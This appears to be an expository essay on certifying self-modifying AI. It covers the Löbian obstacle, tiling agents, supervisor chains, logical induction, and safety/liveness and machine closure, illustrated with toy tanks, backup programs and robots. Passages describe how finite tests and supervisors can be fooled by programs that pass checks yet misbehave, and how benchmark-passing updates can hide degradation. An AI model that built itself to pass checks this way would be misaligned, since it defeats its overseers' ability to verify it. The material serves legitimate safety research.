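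Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the rewriting rule can avoid his theorem, though it limits self-improvement. He is more skeptical of requiring a new proof at every rewrite, because there is no general guarantee that re-certification will be correct. He also argues that a chain of certificates, one for each version, never certifies lasting safety. But the certificates in the induction together do so, because each one also proves that the next version keeps the check. If the search for a proof fails, the system only misses an improvement.

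He could reply that a system restricted in this way is no longer fully general. That is true by his definition, which requires unrestricted self-modification. But then his conclusion is much less surprising, because a system that can turn into anything could turn into something unsafe. A system with an acceptance check rejects some safe successors because it can't prove them safe, but it doesn't have to stop changing.

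Verification takes time, so a new version that starts acting before the verifier has finished runs without a certificate for a while. One proposed remedy is to halt the system until verification finishes, but that could be dangerous for a moving car. The acceptance check instead lets the old version keep working in the meantime. The proof then has to cover whatever state the system will be in when the switch happens, which is why Schmidhuber's target theorem refers to a future time t₁.

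### Chains of supervisors

Another proposal has a second AI system supervise the first, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this can't provide a guarantee either. In his model, every supervisor can run any computation and rewrites itself by a rule that satisfies the conditions of his theorem. No algorithm can then determine in general whether a supervisor will remain reliable after its next rewrite. Adding another supervisor creates the same problem one level up, and the top supervisor is always unsupervised.

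This objection holds for a tower of systems that all rewrite themselves freely, but the top of the tower can be a small proof checker that never changes. The safety guarantee still depends on the checker being correct, as premise 3 requires, but engineers can examine one fixed program far more thoroughly than an endless series of new ones.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a weaker supervisor can always miss a fault. If it tests a program on a finite set of inputs, the program can behave well on those inputs and badly on another. He shows that this can happen even if the set of tests keeps growing. Suppose version t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and wrongly on every later input. If the tests for version t cover only inputs 0 to t, every version passes all its tests despite being faulty.

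The argument works against tests, but a proof checker isn't limited to a finite set of inputs. The proof for θ = 8 covers all of the infinitely many levels from 0 to 9, and a checker can verify it in a few steps. As with proof-carrying code, the checker can be much simpler than the self-modifying program.

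## When a program must trust its successor's proofs

Every version in the induction above keeps the same acceptance check, and comparing two texts is enough to confirm this. Suppose instead that a successor uses its own method to search for proofs that actions are safe. The current program can check from the successor's code that it takes only actions it has proved safe. To conclude that the successor is safe, the current program must also establish that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem Martin Löb published in 1955 makes this second step difficult.

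### Löb's theorem

Let T be a formal theory (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. We write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ". Proofs are finite texts, and we can encode texts as numbers, so "T proves φ" is itself a statement of arithmetic, which we write as □φ.

If T is sound, "if T proves φ, then φ" is true for every φ. Löb's theorem determines which of these statements T can prove:

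If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

In words, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only if T also proves φ itself.

The proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add "φ is false" to T as a new axiom. The enlarged theory proves that T does not prove φ. But the enlarged theory is consistent exactly when T does not prove φ, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

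For the water tank with a variable drain, let φ be "a controller with threshold 8.5 never lets the level exceed 9", which is false. If T proved "if T proves φ, then φ", it would also prove φ. A sound T therefore can't prove that conditional, even though it is true.

### The obstacle, line by line

Let program A take an action a only if it finds a proof in T of S(a), the statement that a is safe. A proposed successor B follows the same rule but searches faster. Before switching to B, program A needs a proof that B takes only safe actions. The natural argument has three lines:

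1. T ⊢ (B takes a) → □S(a). This follows from B's code, because B acts only on proofs in T.
2. T ⊢ □S(a) → S(a). Whatever T proves safe is safe.
3. T ⊢ (B takes a) → S(a). This follows from lines 1 and 2.

By Löb's theorem, T can prove line 2 only for actions it already proves safe. To use the argument, A would have to find a safety proof for each action B might take. But B was built because it could find proofs A hasn't found.

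Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain why a cleverer search by A would not help in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. If a program could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter than the program. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, who emphasised how hard it is for people to predict agents smarter than themselves. A program that builds a smarter successor therefore has to rely on general facts about how the successor reasons, and line 2 is the most obvious one.

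This problem, known as the Löbian obstacle, is different from undecidability. Every sound verifier misses infinitely many safe programs, and Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that any gate relying on a fixed sound proof system also misses infinitely many real improvements. That might be tolerable if the missed programs were all obscure, but the Löbian obstacle affects the successor one would expect to be easiest to approve, a program that reasons just as the current one does.

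### How much self-trust a program needs

A program can even fail to approve an exact copy of itself. Call a program safe if neither it nor any later version ever performs the forbidden act, whatever successors anyone proposes. Let X be a program whose own actions are harmless and which accepts a proposed successor whenever T proves the successor safe. Then X is safe exactly when T is consistent.

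If X is safe, then T is consistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including that a program which immediately deletes the last copy of a file is safe, so X would accept that program if someone proposed it. This argument is elementary enough to carry out in T, so a proof in T that X is safe would yield a proof in T that T is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, no such proof exists if T is consistent. X therefore can't approve a copy of itself by this rule, although the copy is safe.

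The other direction depends on the kind of statement X has to rely on. "This program never performs the forbidden act" is a "never" statement, which a finite calculation can refute. If it is false, T can follow the program up to the forbidden act, so T proves that the statement is false. If T also proved the statement, T would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore never proves a false "never" statement, and T can verify this reasoning:

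T ⊢ Con(T) → (□φ → φ), for every "never" statement φ

Here Con(T) is the statement that T is consistent. Logicians call "never" statements of this kind Π₁ statements. The result is standard in proof theory, and it means X needs a much weaker assumption than that everything T proves is true.

A consistent theory can still prove false things, so consistency is not enough to trust its proofs of liveness properties. For example, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it stays consistent when we add the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent. The extended theory proves that a search for a contradiction in arithmetic will eventually succeed, which is a false liveness claim. But it still never proves that an unsafe program is safe.

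The result covers only calculations, so it doesn't protect against false axioms about the physical world, such as the one about the tank's pump that made a threshold of 8.5 look safe.

Capping the length of the proofs searched has limited benefit. T can prove that no proof of up to a million characters ends in a contradiction, since there are only finitely many to check. But checking them one by one would take far longer than any search the result is meant to justify.

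### Why the ladder of theories runs out

X can't prove that T is consistent, but the designers can add this as an axiom. Call the original theory T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom "T₀ is consistent". A program that uses T₁ can prove that a successor relying on proofs in T₀ is safe. It still can't approve a successor that uses T₁, because this would require the consistency of T₁. The designers could then define T₂ as T₁ plus "T₁ is consistent", and so on up the ladder. If the first version starts on the fourth rung, its successors use these theories:

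| Version | Theory it uses | Strongest theory on the ladder whose proofs it can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T₃ | T₂ |
| 2 | T₂ | T₁ |
| 3 | T₁ | T₀ |
| 4 | T₀ | none |

After three rewrites, the program can accept only successors whose behaviour it can verify directly. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites. The designers could also start with a theory that assumes every numbered theory is consistent. The first successor would then have to use a particular numbered theory, so the number of remaining rewrites would again be finite.

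The ladder also works against self-improvement, because each version can prove less than the one that built it, however much faster its code may be.

### When the obstacle does not arise

A program doesn't need line 2 if it can verify a successor's behaviour directly. For example, the proof that a threshold of 8 is safe doesn't refer to what the new controller can prove. Similarly, a program can show that replacing a slow sorting routine with a faster one does no harm by proving that both always return the same list, provided that timing doesn't matter.

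The other solution is to keep the checker fixed and justify it from outside the program. Each version then has to verify only that its successor submits every action and every rewrite to the same checker. The engineers assume that the checker's theory, T, is sound and carry out the induction once, before starting the program. No version has to prove that T's theorems are true, so the acceptance check described earlier works despite Löb's theorem.

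The drawback is that the checker can't improve. A program might discover a more powerful axiom or a better way of representing the world, but it couldn't use either to approve actions unless the engineers had provided for this in advance. This hardly matters for a backup program, but it could be a serious limitation for a system that is supposed to become better at reasoning than its designers.

### Steinhardt's proposal and the millionth successor

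In a 2013 online discussion, Jacob Steinhardt and Benja Fallenstein argued about whether the obstacle matters for real systems. Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on AI and program verification, found MIRI's argument too abstract. He thought it implausible that human reasoning would run into such an obstacle, and the examples he knew from program analysis suggested the opposite of what MIRI argued.

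He described a program in the language C that stores the state of the world in an array, keeps a number called `utility`, and calls a function `chooseAction`. The program may replace this function with a new one, `chooseAction2`, if it can show that the new function eventually does better and continues to do so:

there is an N such that, for all n > N, utility2(n) > utility(n)

Here utility(n) and utility2(n) are the utilities after n steps with the old function and the new one. Steinhardt accepted that this is probably undecidable for arbitrary functions. But the program chooses its own replacement, so it can choose one that is easy to analyse. It could sort the states of the world into finitely many classes, as the verifier did for the backup program, so that it only had to reason about a finite machine. More generally, it could require a safety proof with every modification. This would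 exclude modifications that are safe but not provably safe, which he didn't consider much of a restriction.

Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work began with requiring a proof, and that MIRI was worried about what the proofs would have to establish, not about losing a few unprovable modifications. An engineer can analyse the loops and variables of the first AI system, and perhaps of the second. But the 999,999th system will design the millionth, and it will be far smarter than the engineer and use design principles the engineer doesn't understand. Anyone who wants assurance about the millionth system has to argue that each system builds only safe successors because its own builder built only safe successors. The first AI system can't inspect the millionth design either, so it has to be able to use the same argument. That argument relies on the soundness of proofs, which is where Löb's theorem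 applies.

Fallenstein also pointed out that Steinhardt was already using this reasoning. Steinhardt thought that a system which required a proof before each change would be safe, presumably because he believed that whatever had been proved safe was safe. Yet he called the same inference naive when the AI system made it about itself. He wanted the proofs to be based on an analysis of what the new code does.

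Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the gap between the two positions with a military example. Existing verification techniques might ensure that a drone obeys its rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that runs an entire war is a different problem, because it would devise strategies that nobody anticipated.

Fallenstein then tried to locate the disagreement by imagining a computer emulation of Steinhardt's brain that tried to become superintelligent through billions of small changes to itself while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected that ordinary careful reasoning would let too many mistakes through, and the emulation would stop working or end up with different values. Alternatively, it would realise how much confidence each change required and decline to make most of them. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew to reach that confidence.

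Steinhardt didn't think this captured their disagreement very well. When Fallenstein asked, he agreed, with some hedging, that his view was closer to the following. Human reasoning shows that Löb's theorem doesn't restrict every useful way of thinking, so there is probably some method that resembles human reasoning more than formal logic and is still safe enough for self-modification. Fallenstein agreed that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but doubted that a safe method of this kind existed or that AI researchers would happen to find it.

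An example from Moser and colleagues supports part of Fallenstein's concern about imperfect checks. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks with a time limit, and the first program solves all ten correctly but too slowly. Its benchmark score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another, so after five updates both scores are 5. Every update passes the test, even though the test measures what it was meant to measure. Occasionally running the benchmark with a longer time limit would reveal the damage, so the example doesn't show that proof is the only remedy.

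The discussion ended without agreement. Steinhardt left most of the technical points aside because he was about to meet Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem with MIRI, and hoped to settle them in person. Fallenstein conceded that although toy models of logical agents ran into the obstacle, he had no real example of a self-rewriting general AI system that did, because nobody could write down a general AI system at all.

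Fallenstein seems right that someone needs a general argument about the millionth successor, but the successors themselves don't necessarily have to be able to make it. If a fixed checker stays in place, the engineers' induction already covers all million versions. The disagreement is then about whether a fixed checker is enough for a system, and neither of them had evidence on that.

### Letting a theory approve its equal

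Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could approve successors very much like themselves, without each successor having to use a weaker proof system than the last. They called these tiling agents because the same pattern repeats from one agent to the next, like tiles on a floor.

One construction, due to Herreshoff, is an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory can prove that the next one is sound. Theory number n includes the axiom that theory n + 1 is sound unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. If set theory is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, so each theory can check its own number and then conclude that the next theory is sound.

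The theories in such a sequence are consistent but not sound. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong proved that in any endless sequence where each theory proves the next one sound, every theory implies something false about the ordinary whole numbers. The theories in Herreshoff's sequence imply that set theory contains a contradiction. Because they are consistent, they prove no false statements that something will never happen, but they can prove false statements that something will eventually happen. For example, each program in a series can prove that its successor will get a button pressed and leave the task to that successor, so that no program ever presses it, just as no version ever copied the file.

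Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism instead uses a single theory that contains an unspecified whole number, κ. If the theory proves a statement about κ, and κ is greater than 0, a special rule lets it conclude that the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ. This rule is slightly weaker than line 2 of the obstacle, which is enough to avoid Löb's theorem.

A program that uses this theory has to prove that nothing forbidden happens for the next κ steps. Suppose it hands over to a successor after one step. The successor uses the same theory, so it acts only if it has proved that the following κ steps are safe. From this, the current program can conclude that the first κ − 1 of those steps are safe. Adding the step it verified itself gives the κ steps it had to prove safe. The successor can approve its own successor in the same way.

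Someone reasoning outside the theory can show by induction that everything it proves is true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the special rule never applies. If the theory's conclusions are true when κ is n, the rule gives only true conclusions when κ is n + 1. Each program proves safety for κ steps, and κ could be any number, so the chain is safe forever. The programs themselves can't conclude that the chain is safe forever. The method also depends on goals that divide neatly into steps, which prohibitions do but a goal like "press the button eventually" does not.

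Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took this approach further in 2015 with HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They built a model of the logic inside the logic and derived a principle of the form "if φ is provable, then φ" for statements that mean the same inside and outside the model. Doing this once requires assuming that a large cardinal exists, an infinite set so big that ordinary set theory can't prove it exists. With an endless hierarchy of large cardinals, the principle extends to model polymorphism, a method designed for programs that replace themselves repeatedly. Model polymorphism uses an unspecified model where the earlier method used an unspecified number. Their work is the most developed of the logical remedies as software, since its proofs run in a real proof assistant, but it also needs by far the strongest mathematical assumptions.

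All these methods are for agents that act on certainties. The draft on tiling agents extends its formalism to environments that are deterministic but partly unknown, and only crudely to uncertain ones. In the discussion of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader doubted that research on this model would be relevant to the systems people eventually build, because a self-improving system could be modeled in countless other ways, such as a national economy or a chess program that tunes its own scoring. Yudkowsky replied that a precise model is useful even if it is wrong, because researchers can say exactly what it fails to do.

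He had two such failures in mind. The first is that further information can overturn a probable conclusion, but not a theorem. A valid proof is equally good whoever proposed the candidate, but an estimate that the candidate is probably safe may be worthless if the proposer chose which evidence to show. An acceptance check that relies on such estimates therefore has to consider where proposals come from. The second is that an agent with limited computing power can't prove that a successor is the best possible, and if it settles for "good enough", it may accept one that is barely adequate. Yudkowsky thought the Gödel machine's test, which compares switching with carrying on, was underspecified.

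### Replacing proof with probability

A natural response is to weaken line 2 from "whatever T proves is true" to "my successor's conclusions are very probably true". Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that any probabilistic agent would approve its successors. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the difficulties carry over directly to early probabilistic logics.

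Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to let a system of probabilities describe itself without contradiction. If the system assigns a statement a probability strictly between a and b, it assigns probability 1 to the claim that its probability for that statement lies between a and b. It can't have exact information about its own probabilities.

A self-referential sentence shows why this small amount of vagueness is needed. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than one half". If the system gave G a probability of 0.3, it would be certain that this probability was below one half, so it would have to give G a probability of 1. If it gave G a probability of 0.7, it would be certain that G was false and would have to give it 0. The only consistent value is exactly 0.5, and the system remains uncertain whether its probability for G is slightly below one half.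 If it knew its own probabilities exactly, even 0.5 would lead to a contradiction.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that such probabilities exist, but no computer can calculate them. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, can run on a computer. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders bet on mathematical statements, and sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. These prices have a property close to what line 2 was meant to supply. In the long run, if the system supposes that its later self will give a statement a probability above 90 per cent, it gives that statement a probability of roughly 90 per cent or more.

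This is a form of self-trust that no consistent theory can have about its own proofs, but it is much weaker because it holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the system must run before its probabilities become reliable. The early period matters as much as the rest for a safety property, since one bad rewrite is enough to violate it. The basic algorithm is also far too slow to use.

### Tiling theorems since 2025

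More recent work has moved from proofs about successors to whether an agent has any reason to change itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier versions trust later ones in this sense.

Some common theories of rational choice fail this test. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45 on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just loses the agent $10. An agent that reconsiders at that point will refuse, so before the toss it has a reason to rewrite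 itself into an agent that pays.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. An agent following it pays the $10 and gains nothing by rewriting itself. Demski and colleagues give what they believe are the first published tiling theorems for this theory, though they describe their results as sketches.

Their first theorem concerns a version of the agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. They assume that the environment rewards only what the agent does, not how it works internally. Then for every policy that involves self-modification, there is one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because such an agent makes all its decisions in a single calculation, so no version of it has to trust another.

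A more relevant theorem covers an agent that chooses each response separately, knowing the rule it will use for its other choices but not what those choices will be. The theorem assumes that each self-modification changes only one response and can't force any further modification. It also assumes that the agent values its future best choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this last assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle, and it removes much of the difficulty the theorem was meant to address.

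The working note *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken this assumption. It shows that an error of size ε in the agent's estimate makes self-modification look better by at most ε, because the later steps of the proof do not amplify the error. It also combines logical induction with a model of an agent that learns from experience, and gives conditions under which the average error shrinks to zero.

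An average that shrinks to zero is a weak safety guarantee because the mistakes may never stop. If the agent misjudges a rewrite at every square-numbered step (1, 4, 9, 16 and so on), it makes only 1,000 mistakes in the first million steps, and the share of mistakes tends to zero, but it keeps making them forever. The note also offers a way to drop its remaining assumption about how the agent's choices affect one another, but the agent must then explore its environment, which could be dangerous where some actions can't be undone.

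*Working through a small tiling result* (2025), a post by James Payor, addresses the original problem about proofs. It considers a program that accepts provably safe successors but can't prove itself safe, and proposes a modification that restores its self-trust. The field remains small. In *seeking collaborators*, Demski looked for people to spend ten hours a week on tiling theorems and said he had no funding for the project.

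Even a perfect tiling theorem for updateless agents would guarantee only that an agent keeps the goals it already has. A tank controller rewarded only for a high water level would still have no incentive to stay within the limit of 9.

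## Whether safety and utility requirements can be met together

A tank controller can keep the water at or below level 9 by never adding any, and a backup program can avoid deleting the last copy of a file by never touching the disk. To be useful, though, the controller has to add water and the backup program has to make copies. Every requirement on a program's behaviour splits into a safety part and a liveness part, and engineers can prove the two parts separately. But being able to split a requirement this way doesn't guarantee that there is a program that meets both parts.

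### Splitting a requirement in two

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a behaviour as an infinite sequence of states. If the program stops, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its possible behaviours belong to the set.

A property P is a safety property if every behaviour that violates P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. For example, "never delete the last copy of a file" is a safety property of a backup program, because nothing the program does after deleting the last copy can undo the violation. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies P. "Every file is eventually copied" is a liveness property, because however long a file has been waiting, the program might still copy it.

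Many requirements combine a safety property with a liveness property. For example, "Eventually delete the old version, but only after writing the new one" requires that the program never delete the old version before writing the new one (safety) and that it eventually delete the old version (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that any property can be split into two such parts.

The proof constructs the two parts, S and L, from P. S contains every behaviour for which each finite beginning can be continued to some behaviour in P. L contains every behaviour that is in P or outside S.

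- S is a safety property. A behaviour outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation in P, and every behaviour with that beginning is also outside S.
- L is a liveness property. If a finite sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.
- S and L together give exactly P. Every behaviour in P is in both, and a behaviour in S can be in L only if it is in P.

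The theorem doesn't show that a program can meet P, because even an impossible requirement has a safety part and a liveness part. If P is contradictory, for example, it contains no behaviours, so S contains none and L contains all of them.

### Two proofs about one program

The split is useful because the two parts need different kinds of proof. *Reactive Safety* (2011) explains that safety proofs usually use induction on the program's steps, as the invariant proofs in earlier examples did. Liveness proofs usually use a measure that keeps decreasing until the required event happens.

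Suppose new files join the back of a queue, and a backup program runs this loop:

```
repeat:
    wait until the queue contains a file
    copy the file at the front
    take that file off the queue
```

For any particular file, the measure is the number of files ahead of it. Each round lowers this number by one, and new arrivals don't raise it because they join at the back. The number can't fall below 0, so the file eventually reaches the front and the program copies it. The proof works even if the queue never empties, but it assumes that each copy operation finishes. It also needs a measure that can't decrease forever, such as a whole number. A distance that halves in every round wouldn't work, because it keeps decreasing without ever reaching 0.

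A proof that something eventually happens sets no deadline. Lamport (2024), in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*, concedes that such a guarantee is useless in theory, because "eventually" could mean a billion years. He still recommends proving it, because it is easier than proving that a program meets a deadline, and a program that never finishes can't meet one. Working out why a program finishes also helps its designers judge how long it will take.

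If every behaviour of a program satisfies S and, under the same assumptions, every behaviour satisfies L, then the program satisfies both and no further proof is needed. But if one program satisfies S and a different program satisfies L, there may be no program that satisfies both.

*Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) gives two requirements for an elevator. The safety requirement is that it go to a floor only after somebody has called it there, and the liveness requirement is that it eventually go to every floor where somebody has called it. An elevator that never moves meets only the safety requirement, and one that visits every floor in turn forever, whether or not anyone has called, meets only the liveness requirement. An engineer can't learn from these two examples how to build an elevator that meets both. In this case an ordinary elevator does,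 but showing this requires proving both requirements for that same elevator.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* describes two-instruction programs that each load a fixed number and return it. These programs meet three requirements at once: they never perform the forbidden act, publish nothing that could reveal the secret, and answer every request in two steps. Pérez-Acle analyses the requirements only separately.

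The do-nothing program meets only the first two requirements, because it never answers. The two-instruction programs also meet the response requirement, which covers only whether an answer arrives, but they are hardly more useful because each gives the same answer to every request. They prove that safety and liveness requirements can be compatible. How much useful work a safe program can do depends on the particular requirements.

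### How a combination fails

Two requirements can contradict each other even if each is easy to meet alone. *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a discussion on a mailing list for the specification language TLA+, gives the example of a number that starts at 1 or 2, may change only by doubling, and must eventually equal 17. A program can easily obey the doubling rule or reach 17, but it can't do both, because the rule allows only powers of 2.

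Liveness properties can also contradict each other. No lamp can satisfy both "eventually stays on forever" and "eventually stays off forever", yet each is a liveness property because it could still come true after any finite history.

Two requirements can be compatible and still rule out every useful program. *Reactive Safety* describes a coffee machine that can meet both its requirements only by answering every request with an immediate failure message. Proving that some program meets both requirements therefore would not show that the machine will serve coffee.

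A less obvious failure occurs when the safety and liveness proofs rely on assumptions that cannot both be true. For example, the safety proof for a backup program might assume that the computer is offline, so that no other machine can delete its files, while the liveness proof assumes a working connection to a backup server. Both proofs may be valid, but the program never has both guarantees at once. If the safety proof assumes A₁ and the liveness proof assumes A₂, the combined guarantee holds only when A₁ and A₂ are both true, and someone has to check that this is possible.

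The safety and utility proofs may also use different models of the world. In the safety proof's model, a copy might exist only once the disk has confirmed that it stored the data, while in the utility proof's model, a copy exists as soon as the program sends the write command. The program could then "eventually copy every file" according to the utility proof while a faulty disk stores nothing, and the safety proof might still be sound. Because both theorems use the word "copy", a reader could easily conclude that the program makes the copies its safety proof refers to.

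Following a safety rule can also leave a program unable to reach its goal. Lamport gives an example that applies to two programs sharing a printer. When a program wants to print, it raises a flag, waits until the other program's flag is down, prints, and then lowers its own flag. The programs never print at the same time, but if both raise their flags before either checks the other's, both wait forever. In a repaired version, one program lowers its flag when it finds the other's raised, waits for the other to finish, and then tries again.

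Adding the condition "both programs keep taking steps whenever they can" to the mathematical description of the original version would not fix the problem. The description would rule out the deadlock only by excluding a step that the real code can take.

### A robot in four rooms

Suppose a robot starts in room A of a building with four rooms. It must never enter room B and must eventually reach room C. It can stay where it is or go through a door, and every door works in only one direction:

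| Room | Its doors lead to |
|---|---|
| A | B, C and D |
| B | C |
| C | nowhere |
| D | B |

A robot can go from A to D without breaking the ban. But the only exit from D leads to B, so the robot must then either stay in D forever and miss the goal or leave and break the ban. Once it is in D, no program can meet both requirements, even though it hasn't yet broken the ban.

The missing condition is machine closure. A safety property S and a liveness property L are machine closed if every finite behaviour that S allows can be continued to satisfy both S and L. The ban on B and the goal of reaching C are not machine closed because the ban allows "A, then D", which cannot be continued to reach C without B. *Preserving Liveness* (Abadi, Alpern and colleagues, 1991) quotes a description of such a failure as a scheduler "painting itself into a corner".

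Reaching C is a liveness property even though a robot in D can't safely reach it, because the ordinary definition of liveness covers every sequence of states, including those in which the robot walks through walls. *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* uses a notion of relative liveness that covers only the behaviours of a given system. Reaching C is not a liveness property relative to the behaviours that the doors and the ban allow.

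Banning D as well as B fixes this. The robot can then only be in A or C. From A it can go to C, and in C it has already reached its goal, so the new ban and the goal are machine closed. The extra ban excludes no successful behaviour, because a robot that enters D can never meet both original requirements.

The same repair works whenever at least one behaviour satisfies both S and L. It replaces S with the strongest safety property that follows from S and L together, which allows a finite behaviour only if it can still be extended to satisfy both. Lamport proves that S and L are machine closed exactly when this replacement leaves S unchanged.

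The simple program "If in A, go to C; if in C, stay" now meets both requirements. Its invariant is that the robot is in A or C, and its measure is the number of doors between the robot and C, which falls from 1 to 0.

Choosing the right ban required looking at the whole floor plan. *Machine Closure* (2020) illustrates this with a robot on a grid that may move only up or to the right. A robot that checks only its next step cannot detect that it is entering a dead end.

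A self-modifying program can get stuck in a similar way. If its acceptance check requires only safety, it may install a version that never copies any files and never proposes another successor. This version is safe, but no later rewrite will restore the missing function. To prevent this, the check must also reject successors that make the goal unreachable.

Abadi, Alpern and their co-authors reject a proposal to write only machine-closed specifications. "Never enter B and eventually reach C" is a clear instruction, whereas the ban on D makes sense only for this floor plan. According to a message in *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, a specification should be machine closed if it describes how a system works, but not necessarily if it describes what the system does. The robot's designers can therefore keep the short instruction as their requirement, as long as the rules controlling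 its movements keep it out of D.

If a builder walls up the door from A to C, the only remaining routes to C pass through B. The robot can obey the ban by staying in A or reach the goal by going through B, but it can't do both. Adding a ban on D doesn't help, because a robot in A is already in a dead end. The designers have to add a door, relax the ban or give up the goal.

### When somebody else controls the door

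Suppose there is a door from A to C, and a person decides before each of the robot's moves whether it is open. With both B and D banned, the requirements are still machine closed, because however long the robot has waited, the person might still open the door. But the robot can't guarantee that it will reach C, because the person might keep the door shut forever.

In *Realizable and Unrealizable Specifications of Reactive Systems*, Abadi, Lamport and Wolper treat this situation as a game between a system and its environment. The system wins if the resulting behaviour meets the specification. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. It is consistent if at least one behaviour meets it, which is a much weaker condition. In one of their examples, a register must eventually equal 1, but the environment acts continually, so the system never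 gets a chance to set it.

Determinacy theorems show that for practically any specification people would naturally write, either the system or the environment has a winning strategy. So if no system can guarantee the specification, the environment has a single strategy that defeats every system. Here the strategy is to keep the door shut. Knowing the strategy helps engineers because it shows them what specifically the environment would have to do differently.

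For specifications with finitely many states, they also give an algorithm that determines in at most exponential time whether a winning strategy exists. If one does, the algorithm produces a program that meets the specification. Checking consistency is much easier, but it would be misleading here because the robot reaches C in some behaviours.

Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, observe that specifications are often unrealizable because they leave out assumptions about the environment. They look for an assumption ψ that makes "if ψ, then the specification" realizable. For the robot, ψ could be "the door eventually opens". A robot that waits in A and goes through as soon as the door opens then meets the new specification. "The door is always open" would also work, but it is stronger than necessary.

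The designers also want the assumption to restrict only the environment. Suppose they instead assumed that the robot's battery never runs flat. The robot could then satisfy "if the battery never runs flat, I will reach C" by driving in circles in A until its battery was empty, because the statement is true whenever the assumption is false.

### Expected utility and the price of a violation

"Eventually reach C" is a weak description of usefulness, because it doesn't distinguish a robot that takes a minute from one that takes a year. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) extends safety and liveness to cases where each behaviour has a value, such as its longest response time. A follow-up, *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023), connects these values with ordinary properties through thresholds. For example, "deliver at least 100 parcels" is either true or false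 of each behaviour, so Alpern and Schneider's theorem applies to it.

Expected utility is different because it is an average over a program's possible behaviours. Suppose two robots choose at random between a fast corridor, worth 10 units of utility, and a slow one, worth 0. One takes the fast corridor 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. Both robots have the same two possible behaviours, so they satisfy the same properties of single behaviours, but their expected utilities are 9 and 1. "Expected utility of at least 5" is therefore not a property of single behaviours, and Alpern and Schneider's theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also doesn't apply to confidentiality in Pérez-Acle's sense, which compares two runs.

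A similar division exists for some requirements about probability. *Probably Safe or Live* (2014) applies requirements to the whole tree of a system's possible runs and their probabilities. A requirement counts as safe if every violation has a finite counterexample, and as live if no violation has one. "The chance of ever entering B is at most 1 per cent" is a safety requirement because, if the chance is higher, the runs that enter B within some finite number of steps already have a combined probability above 1 per cent.

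A designer also has to decide how safety and utility compare when they conflict. Suppose a delivery robot has two routes and loses 200 points if it enters B:

| Route | Parcels delivered | Chance of entering B | Parcels minus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 9 | 1 per cent | 9 − 0.01 × 200 = 7 |

With a weighted sum of parcels and penalties, the robot chooses the shortcut, accepting a 1 per cent chance of breaking the ban in exchange for three more parcels. A penalty above 300 would reverse this choice, but a large enough gain would outweigh that penalty too, as with the Gödel machine.

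A hard constraint rules out the shortcut no matter how many parcels it delivers. Lexical priority also selects the detour, because it compares the chances of a violation first and uses the number of parcels only to break ties.

The two rules differ when every route is risky. If the detour had a 0.5 per cent chance of entering B, a hard constraint would exclude both routes, and the robot would need a safe fallback such as staying in A. Lexical priority would still select the detour, even if the shortcut delivered a million parcels and was riskier by only one part in a billion. Real options almost never carry exactly equal risks, so the number of parcels would hardly ever matter under lexical priority.

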